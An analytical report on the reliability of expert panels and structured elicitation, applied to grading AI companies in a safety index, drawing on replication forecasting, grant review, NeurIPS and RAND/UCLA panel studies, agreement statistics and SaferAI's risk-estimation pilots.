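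Most of these were exploratory comparisons among 25 people, and a larger study did not confirm them. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci and colleagues (2025) looked for similar relationships among more than 170 participants. Neither total quiz scores nor experience with preregistration predicted how many claims a person classified correctly.

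### A harder test with pandemic research

The same study also tested the method on 100 claims from preprints (papers posted online before peer review) written in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, with much less favorable results. Nobody could have known the replication outcomes in advance. Replication teams later completed 29 replications with enough statistical power, of which 19 succeeded. Always guessing success would have been right 66% of the time.

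Marcoci and colleagues recruited 98 people with some research experience and 88 undergraduates, who worked in separate IDEA groups. Another team ran a prediction market and a survey on the same claims. The team based the market's starting prices on each paper's p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect.

| Method | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|
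| Always guessing success | 66% |
| Undergraduate groups, first round | 59% |
| Undergraduate groups, second round | 66% |
| Experienced groups, first round | 69% |
| Experienced groups, second round | 64% |
| Prediction market, final price | 69% |
| Survey average | 72% |
| Starting price based on the p-value | 76% |

After discussion, neither set of IDEA groups did better than always guessing success. The undergraduates improved and the experienced groups got worse, so they ended up about equal. The market did slightly better than the IDEA groups, but it got only one more claim right than always guessing success would have, and two fewer than its own starting prices. With 29 claims, none of these gaps means much. The market prices and the survey did correlate more strongly with the outcomes (0.41 and 0.49) than the experienced participants' estimates (0.25) or the undergraduates' (0.18).

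Participants were very good at judging the overall replication rate. Experienced participants expected 65% of the claims to replicate and undergraduates expected 69%, but both groups could barely tell which ones would. A grading panel could fail in the same way, getting the industry's average grade about right but barely distinguishing one company from another.

The experienced groups faced two disadvantages in this test. They knew research methods but had no particular knowledge of subjects such as humour in lockdown Italy, and 13 of the replications used existing data, though the organisers had asked about replications with new data. On the 16 that used new data, the experienced groups were right 72% of the time both before and after discussion, while always guessing success would have been right 69% of the time. The Index's reviewers know their field far better than these groups knew the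 papers' subjects, so their discussions might help more.

Simple rules have done well against markets elsewhere too. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compares earlier market forecasts with a statistical measure of replicability. The markets were too optimistic, and the paper recommends the measure as a cheap alternative. The Future of Life Institute could make a similar comparison by counting how many of its 37 indicators each company satisfies and publishing the count next to the grades. It could then ask reviewers to explain any large difference, although no outcome would show whether the reviewers or the count was right.

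### The SCORE results

The largest test came from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA to find quicker ways of assessing research. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compares repliCATS with Replication Markets, a separate team that used surveys and prediction markets. Both teams made forecasts for 3,000 published papers, and the researchers checked the forecasts against 37 independent, high-powered replications.

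Replication Markets typically classified 73% correctly and repliCATS 68%, a difference of two papers. Both scored 0.76 on the area under the curve, which doesn't depend on a 50% cut-off. That is well above chance but far below the Rotterdam trial's 0.94.

A press release from the Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), gives higher success rates of 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets "by best performing metric". It seems to have swapped the two, because Mody and colleagues report a range of 59% to 78% for repliCATS and 68% to 76% for the markets. The range for repliCATS is probably wide because its forecasts can be combined in many ways. *repliCATS-SCORE*, a description of the project's data, counts 38 aggregation methods. Trying all 38 and quoting the one that best fits the outcomes will overstate how well the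 panel would do next time.

Whether 68% or 73% accuracy is good depends on how often papers replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026), the programme's main replication study, found that 49% of 164 papers and 55% of 274 individual claims replicated. If the 37 replications were typical, always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 51% to 55% of the time. A method with a long-run accuracy of 55% would get at least 25 of 37 right, as repliCATS did, about one time in 12, and at least 27 right, as the markets did, about one time in 50.

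So both methods probably predict better than chance, and the evidence is stronger for the markets. The New York Times (2026) reported that SCORE's experts correctly predicted about three-quarters of 132 replication results, which would be very hard to explain by luck.

Earlier projects show why forecasters' accuracy should be compared with the share of studies that replicated. Wintle and colleagues cite a study of experimental economics in which the market and the survey were each right 61% of the time. Since 61% of the studies replicated, predicting that every study would replicate would have been just as accurate. Wintle and colleagues also cite five preclinical cancer studies, none of which replicated, although 73% of experts' forecasts predicted success.

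The replication rate depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions, and the share of papers that counted as replicated ranged from 29% to 75%. Someone who always guessed failure would have been right 71% of the time under the strictest definition and 25% under the loosest. An organisation that wants to check safety grades against later incidents should expect its outcome to be at least as hard to define as successful replication.

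### What one overall grade can mean

DARPA's Adam Russell, who conceived SCORE, hoped for something like a credit score for science. A company's overall safety grade is similar. Both make most sense if the qualities they combine tend to occur together.

Different measures of a research paper's credibility mostly don't agree. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) compared replicability with reproducibility (getting the same result from the same data and analysis) and robustness (getting a similar result from the same data with other reasonable analyses). The correlations between the three were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. The correlation between robustness and reproducibility is probably distorted, because researchers chose papers for robustness tests partly on whether their results had been reproduced. The typical correlation between these measures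 and other signs of credibility was only 0.08.

When components are this weakly related, the ranking can depend on how they are weighted. In Abatayo and colleagues' sample, education research had the highest replicability (63%) and the lowest reproducibility (25%), while economics had the lowest replicability (43%) and nearly the highest reproducibility (70%). With equal weights, economics scores about 57 and education about 44. If replicability counts for three-quarters of the total, education scores about 54 and economics about 50. These estimates are very uncertain, but even with precise estimates, someone would still have to judge which weights are right.

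The same could happen with the Index's six domains. Anthropic's domain scores in the Winter edition ranged from 1.22 to 3.74, and its overall score gives little indication of either extreme. The Institute, rather than the reviewers, chose to weight the domains equally, which is a judgement about what matters. Improving how reviewers discuss or revise their grades would not change that weighting.

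The domains may well be more closely related than SCORE's measures, since a company that takes safety seriously might do better in all of them. But a high correlation between domain grades would be hard to interpret, because reviewers who grade several domains may let a good impression in one influence their grades in the others. The Institute could check for this by comparing the correlation between domain grades from the same reviewer with the correlation between domain grades from different reviewers. If the first is much stronger, some of it comes from the reviewers.

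An overall grade is useful to readers who share the publisher's priorities. Other readers need the domain scores as numbers so they can apply their own weights.

### Peer review as an elicitation

Academic journals have long used a procedure much like the Index's. An editor picks a few experts, who read a paper separately and recommend a decision. They often disagree. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* (2022), by Marcoci and eight colleagues, all of whom also worked on repliCATS, argues that journals should run peer review as a structured elicitation.

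Marcoci and colleagues point to decades of research on expert judgement and peer review suggesting that editors are wrong to assume they can identify the best experts. If nobody knows in advance whose assessment will be most accurate, they argue, a more structured and transparent process is the best protection against bias and the influence of powerful individuals. They therefore want journals to borrow from elicitation research on how to put together a diverse group, run a constructive discussion and combine opinions openly. In an IDEA-style version, reviewers would answer the same questions privately, compare anonymous answers, discuss them and answer again, and the editor would combine the second answers using a formula fixed beforehand.

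The repliCATS studies partly support the first step, since neither publications nor research experience predicted who would forecast better. They support the remedy less, because discussion helped in Rotterdam but did not help the experienced groups in the pandemic study. Marcoci and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits for peer review itself are untested. Reviewers also judge whether a paper is original and important, and replications cannot show whether those judgments are right.

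A journal could test part of the proposal by randomly assigning submissions to ordinary or structured review, asking both sets of reviewers how likely the main claim is to replicate, and then replicating a sample. The test would also show how much more work structured review takes. According to Fraser and colleagues, repliCATS workshop groups took just under half an hour per claim on average. At that pace, a panel would need about 27 hours to grade nine companies in six domains, and its members would have to read far more for each grade than a summary and one paper.

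## Whether separate panels give the same ratings

The repliCATS panels made forecasts that other researchers could check. Nobody can check a grade such as a C for governance that way, but an organiser can give the same evidence to more reviewers, or to a second panel, and see whether they give the same grade. Researchers have done this with grant applications, manuscripts, medical procedures and, most recently, chatbot answers.

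### Measuring agreement

The share of cases on which two reviewers agree can be misleading, because people often agree by chance. Suppose two reviewers decide whether each of 100 company practices is adequate, and each calls 80 of them adequate. If both chose at random, they would still agree on about 68 (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The kappa statistic corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If they agreed on 74 practices, kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.19. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

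By a common convention, kappa values up to 0.2 count as slight agreement, up to 0.4 as fair, up to 0.6 as moderate, up to 0.8 as substantial and above that as almost perfect. *Fallacies and Possible Remedies of the SYNTAX Score* applies these bands to a score that cardiologists give to diseased coronary arteries. It uses a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. This would also suit letter grades, since a C is closer to a C+ than to an A. The weighted kappa was 0.45 between different cardiologists and only 0.59 when the same cardiologist scored a case twice, so part of the disagreement between cardiologists probably comes from each one's own inconsistency.

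For numerical scores, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

For company grades, τ² is the variance between companies in the average grade a very large pool of reviewers would give each one, and σ² is the variance among reviewers grading the same company. An ICC of 0.3 means that 30% of the variance in individual grades comes from differences between companies and 70% from the reviewers. In this simple model, the ICC is also the expected correlation between two reviewers' grades.

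The ICC depends on how much the companies differ as well as how much the reviewers disagree. If σ is 0.6 grade points and τ is 0.8, the ICC is 0.64. If the same reviewers grade a group of similar companies for which τ is only 0.2, the ICC falls to 0.10, even though σ is still 0.6.

### Reviewers working alone

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually sends a grant application to three scientists, who read it separately and score it from 1 (best) to 9. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) analysed scores from 412 scientists who each reviewed three of 48 real applications, which gave each application about 26 reviews on average. The average of three reviewers' overall scores had a reliability of only 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would have taken 12 reviewers.

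Scientists agreed more about the applicant than about the proposed research, perhaps because publications and past grants are easy to count. Forscher and colleagues point out that these counts may be reliable without being valid.

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) found no agreement among 43 reviewers of 25 applications. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that the researchers were surprised that each reviewer was consistent but reviewers differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score, a lack of scale alignment.

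But these 25 applications were all good enough to win funding, either at once or after revision. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) reports an ICC of 0.34 for a single reviewer across 2,076 NIH applications of all qualities, and 0.61 for the average of three. Dropping about the lowest-scoring third of the applications reduced the estimate to zero. Reviewers can thus be reasonably good at separating strong applications from weak ones and still be unable to rank the strong ones. The applications that Forscher and colleagues used had all eventually won funding too, so their figure of 0.2 is probably also too low for NIH review in general.

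Reviewers' decisions show the same pattern. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81–82% of the time for the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the time for the best ones, and that having more expertise made no difference.

The largest dataset, from Norway, is in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), which covers almost 135,000 reviews from four research funders. The ICC for one review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders, and the average of the three to five reviews that an application typically received had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members. They may notice difficulties on which informed people have different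 views, or they may receive the most complicated applications. Either way, recruiting eminent specialists for a grading panel does not guarantee that they will agree.

Low agreement is common but not universal. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2017) cites reliabilities of 0.19 to 0.23 for single reviewers in Australia and Finland, but also two studies that found much better agreement. One of these, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, covers a large European fellowship programme whose reviewers agreed closely before and after they met. Most applications received high scores, which leaves less room for disagreement.

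Journal reviewers agree with each other no more than grant reviewers do. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel pooled 48 studies of manuscript review in a 2010 meta-analysis and found an average kappa of 0.17 and an average ICC of 0.34.

### Panels that met

The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have twice tested whether a whole committee's decisions are repeatable. In 2014 they sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 43 (26%) of them. In 2021 they repeated the test with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%. Because each committee accepted less than a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on only about 35%. Kappa was therefore roughly 0.26 in 2014 and 0.34 in 2021. In both years, one committee rejected about half or more of the papers that the other accepted.

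These experiments compare only final decisions. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) measured agreement before and after panels talked, which makes it the most useful evidence for a grading panel considering adding a discussion. The researchers divided 42 experienced NIH reviewers into four panels and gave the panels 25 real cancer-research applications. Three members of a panel scored each application privately. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half, the three reviewers announced final scores, and the other members added their own.

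The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be interpreted much like kappa but allows more than two raters and missing scores.

| Scores | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, before discussion | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Three reviewers, after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

After discussion, members of the same panel agreed much more with each other, but the panels agreed less with one another. On the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.7 points to 1.3. For one application, three panels had average ratings of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 before discussion and 2.0, 2.7 and 5.0 after it. A fourth panel had put the same application in its bottom half and never discussed it.

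Recordings of the meetings suggest how this happened. In one panel, all three reviewers had announced a 4 when the chair remarked that a 4 was a very good score for an application with such serious problems. One reviewer changed to a 5, the worse score, and the other two immediately followed. These reviewers had now agreed on what a 4 meant, but reviewers in another panel had no such conversation and gave the same application a 3.

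This evidence is limited because it covers only twelve applications, and chance alone would produce a change in the gap as large as this about one time in 20. The panels also mostly compared strong applications, which lowers agreement. NIH rules account for some of the agreement within panels, because members who haven't reviewed an application are expected to score it within the range its three reviewers announce, or to tell the panel if they don't. IDEA's private second estimates avoid that pressure. But Pier and colleagues also cite a Finnish study in which 30 reviewers, randomly assigned to two panels, assessed the same 65 applications. Discussion did not make scores more reliable in that study either.

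### The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method

Medicine has a more structured procedure, the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which researchers have tested with parallel panels. RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it to find out which medical procedures doctors carry out too often or too rarely.

The organisers write a long list of clinical scenarios, each describing a type of patient who might receive the procedure. The experts, often nine from different specialties, privately rate how appropriate the procedure is for each scenario, from 1 to 9. They then meet to discuss the scenarios, and each expert sees their own ratings alongside the distribution of everyone else's. They may rewrite unclear scenarios before privately rating them all again. In early RAND panels, members generally agreed more in the second round of ratings than in the first.

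The panel doesn't have to agree. As *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* explains, organisers use the median rating to class a procedure as inappropriate (1 to 3), uncertain (4 to 6) or appropriate (7 to 9) for a scenario. They also apply a fixed test for disagreement, such as whether at least one expert chose 1 to 3 while another chose 7 to 9. Some organisers discard the most extreme rating before applying this test. If the test shows disagreement, they record that the panel could not settle the question.

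The Index has no such category, so a published C may be an average of As and Fs. An organiser could borrow the RAND rule and print "reviewers disagreed" whenever one reviewer gave a B or higher and another gave a D or lower.

In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) ran three nine-member panels in parallel on each of two procedures, hysterectomy and coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart. Kappa across the three panels was 0.52 for identifying overuse of revascularisation, 0.51 for identifying overuse of hysterectomy, and 0.83 for identifying patients who needed revascularisation. By the usual convention, the first two values indicate moderate agreement and the third almost perfect agreement. All three are well above the NeurIPS figures.

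Even with a moderate kappa, the choice of panel could matter a lot. When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's ratings to real patients, the share of procedures that counted as inappropriate was twice as high with one panel's ratings as with another's. A hospital's "overuse rate" could therefore double without any change in what its doctors did. *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the research and concluded that the method is reliable and valid enough to assess the overuse and underuse of surgical procedures. That conclusion is fair when the method is used to find patterns across many patients, but more doubtful when it is used to publish a single number, such as an overuse rate.

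A later comparison of panels that worked entirely by mail with panels that met in person found kappas of 0.57 for overuse of revascularisation, 0.70 for overuse of hysterectomy and 0.76 for underuse of revascularisation. Mail panels agreed with in-person panels about as well as in-person panels agreed with one another. One kind of panel called hysterectomy appropriate and the other called it inappropriate in only three of 636 cases. An institute whose reviewers are too busy to meet might lose little by running both rounds in writing.

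RAND's panels may agree better than grant panels because whether to operate on a patient with particular symptoms and test results is a narrower question than whether a research proposal is excellent. The scenarios also range from patients who plainly need the procedure to patients who plainly don't, which raises kappa just as a varied set of companies raises the ICC. The final ratings are also private, which may help. The studies did not vary these features separately, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

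A safety index could also use narrower questions. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores governments' AI policies on sub-criteria with ordered levels and ties each score to the legal provision that supports it. A second team could apply such a scheme to the same documents and see exactly where its scores differ from the first team's.

Easy scenarios can make a panel look more reliable than it is on the cases that matter. In *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels*, three panels rated 2,894 scenarios, but the 1,020 actual patients whose records the researchers examined fell into only 259 of them. Researchers therefore have to measure agreement on the cases that occur. For an index, these are the nine companies it grades, especially any two whose order readers care about.

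Parallel panels are expensive, but some organisers plan them from the start. *Quality Indicators for Transition from Pediatric to Adult Care*, a protocol for a study of young people with chronic conditions, includes two online panels with ratings before and after discussion, and a check on whether the panels' final results match.

### How many reviewers a panel needs

If k reviewers grade each company and the organisers average their grades, the variance due to reviewers falls from σ² to σ²/k. Putting this into the formula for the ICC, and writing r for the reliability of a single reviewer, gives the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

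Rₖ = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.3, the average rating from three reviewers has a reliability of 0.9/1.6, or 0.56, and the average from seven has a reliability of 2.1/2.8, or 0.75. A reliability of 0.75 means that if a second panel of seven similar reviewers graded the same companies separately, the two panels' averages should correlate at about 0.75.

| Reliability of one reviewer | Three reviewers | Seven reviewers | Twelve reviewers |
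|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The top row roughly matches the NIH applications that Forscher and colleagues studied, and the next two cover most of the Norwegian funders' range. Hesselberg and colleagues treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability, and calculate that the Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach it. Nobody has published a single-reviewer reliability figure for AI safety grades. If it were 0.3, the Index's full panel of seven would just reach the threshold, but a domain with only the three grades that the Winter edition required would fall well short.

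Each extra reviewer raises a panel's reliability by less than the one before. Doubling a panel from seven to fourteen reviewers would raise its reliability from 0.75 to 0.86. Keeping seven reviewers but raising the reliability of each from 0.3 to 0.5, perhaps through clearer grade descriptions, would raise the panel's reliability to 0.88.

The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, so organisers have to calculate r from first-round scores, before reviewers discuss their ratings. In Pier and colleagues' study, agreement within a panel was 0.090 before discussion. For three reviewers, the formula then predicts agreement of 0.23 between panels, and the observed value was 0.231. The study was too small to expect so close a match, but the formula was clearly about right. Using scores from after discussion would have greatly overestimated agreement between panels. Agreement within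 a panel had risen to 0.665, which gives 0.95 for a panel of ten, but the observed agreement between panels was slightly below zero.

Hesselberg and colleagues also warn that higher agreement after a discussion does not necessarily mean higher reliability. Sending the same applications to separate panels would be the most direct test, but they consider it too expensive for most funders, so independent scores given before discussion are the best available evidence. An organiser of a safety index would therefore have to keep the first-round grades even if it published only the second-round ones.

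### Errors that do not average out

A larger panel does nothing about mistakes that its members share. Suppose reviewers' errors about a company have a standard deviation of 0.6 and correlate with one another at ρ, because everyone has read the same sheets or has a similar background. The variance of the panel's average is then

0.6² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The standard error for seven reviewers is 0.23 if ρ is zero and 0.36 if ρ is 0.25. If ρ is 0.25, the standard error would not fall below 0.30 even with a thousand reviewers.

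Agreement statistics cannot detect an error that all the reviewers share, and may even improve because of it. If every reviewer overrates companies that write long policy documents, the gap between those companies and the others widens in everyone's grades. The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats the wider gap as a real difference between companies, so it rises. A second panel working from the same evidence sheets would probably make the same error. To find it, the organisers would need a second team of staff to collect the evidence from scratch.

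Reviewers can also disagree consistently because they have different ideas of good practice. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages from people with symptoms such as delusions or suicidal thoughts. The psychiatrists rated eight qualities, each on a 5-point scale with detailed descriptions, after spending 90 minutes practising and comparing their ratings. The ICC for a single rater still ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. Pooled over all eight, it was 0.27 for a single rater and 0.53 for the average of the three.

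The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers that risked encouraging suicide than about answers that risked punishing behaviour linked to attention deficit disorder, where guidelines are less prescriptive. They agreed least on whether a chatbot had been clear about its limits. On this quality, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2, including almost all of those that another psychiatrist gave a 4.

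Interviews showed that the strict rater wanted chatbots to state that they were AI, not professionals. The more lenient rater was satisfied if the chatbot did not claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. Both positions are reasonable, and more practice with the scale would have reconciled them only if one psychiatrist had given up a considered opinion.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that an average of such ratings is an arithmetic compromise that may match nobody's clinical judgement, and that more raters would not solve the problem. That goes a little too far, because averaging the ratings of many psychiatrists would produce a stable number, and a second large group from the same profession would produce nearly the same one. But the number would depend on how many psychiatrists of each persuasion the organisers had recruited. The study also has only three raters, and since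 nobody rated an answer twice, some of what looks like principled disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency.

The Index's panel could easily be divided in similar ways. One reviewer may think a company should prove its models safe before release, while another thinks it should have a good process for finding problems. They will grade the same safety framework differently, however carefully they both read it, so the grade depends partly on which reviewers the organisers choose.

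### The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI

In the Summer 2026 Index, Anthropic scored 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28, a gap of 0.38. The Institute doesn't publish the spread of its reviewers' grades, so any estimate of how much this gap means has to rest on assumptions. Suppose that:

- seven reviewers each gave both companies an overall grade;
- the reviewers' grades for a company have a standard deviation of 0.6, a little more than half a letter grade;
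- all the errors are independent, including a reviewer's errors about the two companies.

The standard error of each company's average is then 0.6/√7, or 0.23. The standard error of the difference is √2 times as large:

0.6 × √(2/7) = 0.32

The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is about 1.2 standard errors. If the two companies were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in four. A 95% interval for the true difference runs from −0.25 to 1.01, so it includes the possibility that OpenAI deserves the higher grade. If nothing else were known about the companies, a second panel of seven would have about an 80% chance of also grading Anthropic higher.

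The result depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation, which would have to be below about 0.36 for the gap to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The real Index is also more complicated because different reviewers grade different domains. Having fewer reviewers per domain would make the scores less certain, but averaging six domains would make them more certain if each reviewer's errors were largely unrelated across domains.

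Larger gaps are much less likely to be due to the choice of reviewers. Under the same assumptions, the 0.69-point gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is about 2.2 standard errors, and the 2.33-point gap between Anthropic and Mistral is more than seven. The reliability of the seven-reviewer averages would be about 0.93 across all nine companies but only about 0.5 among the top three, though the second figure is a rough estimate because it rests on only three companies. As with the NIH applications, a panel can reliably separate the leading companies from the weakest ones without reliably ranking the leaders.

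The independence assumption is the easiest to doubt, because some people are harsher graders than others. If a reviewer grades every company 0.5 points lower than a colleague would, both Anthropic and OpenAI lose 0.5 points and the difference between them stays the same. If half of the variance among reviewers, 0.18 out of 0.36, comes from such differences in harshness, only the other half affects the comparison. The standard error of the difference then falls to √(2 × 0.18/7), or 0.23, and the gap becomes about 1.7 standard errors.

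The share of variance that comes from leniency differs between fields. Hesselberg and colleagues found that removing every reviewer's general leniency or strictness from the Norwegian scores would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Nearly all the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications, and ranking the applications doesn't cancel such errors. If AI safety reviewers are like the Norwegian ones, 0.32 is about right. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists differed far more in leniency. The most generous averaged 4.19 and the strictest 3.64, and the two were 1.7 points apart on a 5-point scale when rating how clear the chatbots were about their limits.

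Differences in reviewers' leniency can change the grades even when they barely affect the ranking. Forscher and colleagues estimated that judging an application's significance with a reliability of 0.5 would take 17 reviewers if only the ranking mattered, but 21 if the scores had to be right in absolute terms. If one of the Index's seven reviewers were replaced by someone who graded every company a full letter lower wherever the scale allowed it, scores would fall by up to 0.14. The ranking would hardly change, but Google DeepMind would drop from a C to a C- and Meta from a D+ to a D.

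Organisers can partly correct for leniency. Without a correction, the standard error of a single company's score stays at 0.23 even if half the variance comes from leniency. OpenAI's score of 2.28 then has a 95% interval from 1.84 to 2.72, which covers every grade from C- to B-.

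## Structured elicitation already tried on AI risk

Researchers have run Delphi and IDEA panels to estimate how dangerous AI is. So far, there is only a detailed proposal for using such panels to grade the companies that build it.

### A rubric for a Delphi study

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a way to grade companies' safety frameworks, which SaferAI also rates. Reviewers would give each framework seven grades, one for each criterion in the table.

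| Category | Criterion | What reviewers judge |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | How likely the framework, if followed, is to keep risks acceptable |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Whether it allows for uncertainty, for example through safety margins |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard the commitments are to meet |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely the company is to keep them |
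| Adherence | Empowerment | Whether the staff responsible have enough resources and autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Whether third parties review the framework and audit its use |

Twenty-one indicators break the criteria into narrower questions, such as whether the company stress-tests its framework. As in the AI Safety Index, reviewers would consider the indicators without grading each one.

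Grades run from A to F, including E. Each grade describes how fully the framework meets the criterion, how much room for improvement is left, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. Alaga and colleagues warn that reviewers may struggle to tell the middle grades apart, and may grade inconsistently because qualities such as robustness are hard to measure.

They suggest three ways to apply the rubric. A survey would collect grades and reasons from independent experts, preferably more than 20. An audit would give outsiders confidential documents and access to staff, but would depend on the company's cooperation. A Delphi study would have these steps:

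1. Experts grade every criterion and write down their reasons.
2. The organisers send back the combined grades and an anonymous summary of the reasons.
3. The experts discuss them in a workshop.
4. Each expert may change their grades.
5. The organisers report the final assessment and say where the experts agreed and disagreed.

The organisers can choose to repeat the cycle until the experts agree. The workshop makes this process closer to IDEA than to RAND's questionnaires.

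Alaga and colleagues name two main drawbacks of Delphi studies. The studies take a lot of time and coordination, so many experts may not respond. To grade the twelve frameworks that SaferAI rated, each expert would have to give and justify 84 grades in each round. The second drawback is that experts may move towards the views of leading figures in the field instead of the strongest arguments. Keeping the second grades private would reduce that pressure, but Alaga and colleagues do not say whether those grades would be private.

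They advise against a single overall grade. A framework with an F for both credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it got an A for everything else. On the Index's grade-point scale, those seven grades average 2.86, a B-, which is better than any company's overall grade in the Summer 2026 edition. For anyone who still wants one number, Alaga and colleagues suggest multiplying the categories instead:

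overall score = (w₁ × effectiveness) × (w₂ × adherence) × (w₃ × assurance)

A zero for effectiveness then makes the overall score zero. But the weights don't affect the ranking, because they multiply every company's score by the same number, w₁w₂w₃. To make effectiveness count for more, the organisers would have to raise it to a power, for example by squaring it.

Nobody seems to have run the Delphi study. Stelling and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Alaga and colleagues had proposed criteria without applying them, and no later application appears to have been published.

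A shortage of willing experts is probably not the whole explanation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks. However, an expert can rate a familiar risk from general knowledge, while a grader has to read each company's policy closely.

### SaferAI's pilot

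SaferAI has used IDEA to estimate risks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of what an AI model's score on a computer-security benchmark implies about real crime. Experts looked at five contest puzzles of increasing difficulty. For each puzzle, they assumed it was the hardest a model could solve and estimated the chance that a criminal group using that model would succeed at one step of an attack. Forecasters in another study had put the chance without AI at 25%.

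The organisers invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and seven finished. They later dropped the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. The workshop took two hours. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise their estimates.

The organisers split the experts into two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation. The table shows the average estimates of the five experts who have an estimate for every puzzle, three in Group A and two in Group B.

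| Puzzle | Group A, before discussion | Group A, after | Group B, before discussion | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 31% | 28% | 25% | 26% |
| 2 | 44% | 42% | 29% | 28% |
| 3 | 40% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 52% | 58% | 34% | 33% |
| 5 (hardest) | 70% | 72% | 38% | 38% |

On the fourth puzzle, Group A's estimates ranged from 40% to 60% before the discussion and from 55% to 60% afterwards. Group B finished in complete agreement, but the gap between the groups grew from 18 points to 25. The four NIH panels had shown the same pattern, with more agreement within each panel after discussion but less between panels. On the first three puzzles, though, discussion slightly narrowed the gap between Groups A and B.

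The groups settled on different arguments. Group A thought that a model that could solve hard puzzles would help criminals a lot, because many of them lack technical skill. Group B thought that contest puzzles are weak evidence about real attacks because they are too tidy. Both arguments are sensible, but an organiser with only Group A would have reported about 72% for the hardest puzzle and been reassured by the narrow spread. Averaging all five experts' final estimates gives 58%, although none of those estimates was between 38% and 70%.

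Discussion may not have caused all of the divergence, since harder puzzles leave more room for disagreement. But it did affect estimates that were supposed to be independent. One Group B member, explaining their first estimate for the last puzzle, wrote that discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard the puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network. The group had already discussed four puzzles by then, so this was no longer a true first-round score. A grading panel would have the same problem if it graded and discussed one company at a time, so it should collect every private grade before the first discussion.

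### Nine experts and fifty estimates

SaferAI published its main study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025. Experts made their first estimates in their own time, met online with superforecasters as facilitators, and then made their second estimates in their own time.

The organisers approached 43 cybersecurity experts with a track record in the field or in similar studies, and nine accepted. They call this a convenience sample. Because about four in five declined, the panel may over-represent people who already find AI risk important, and no procedure after recruitment will correct that.

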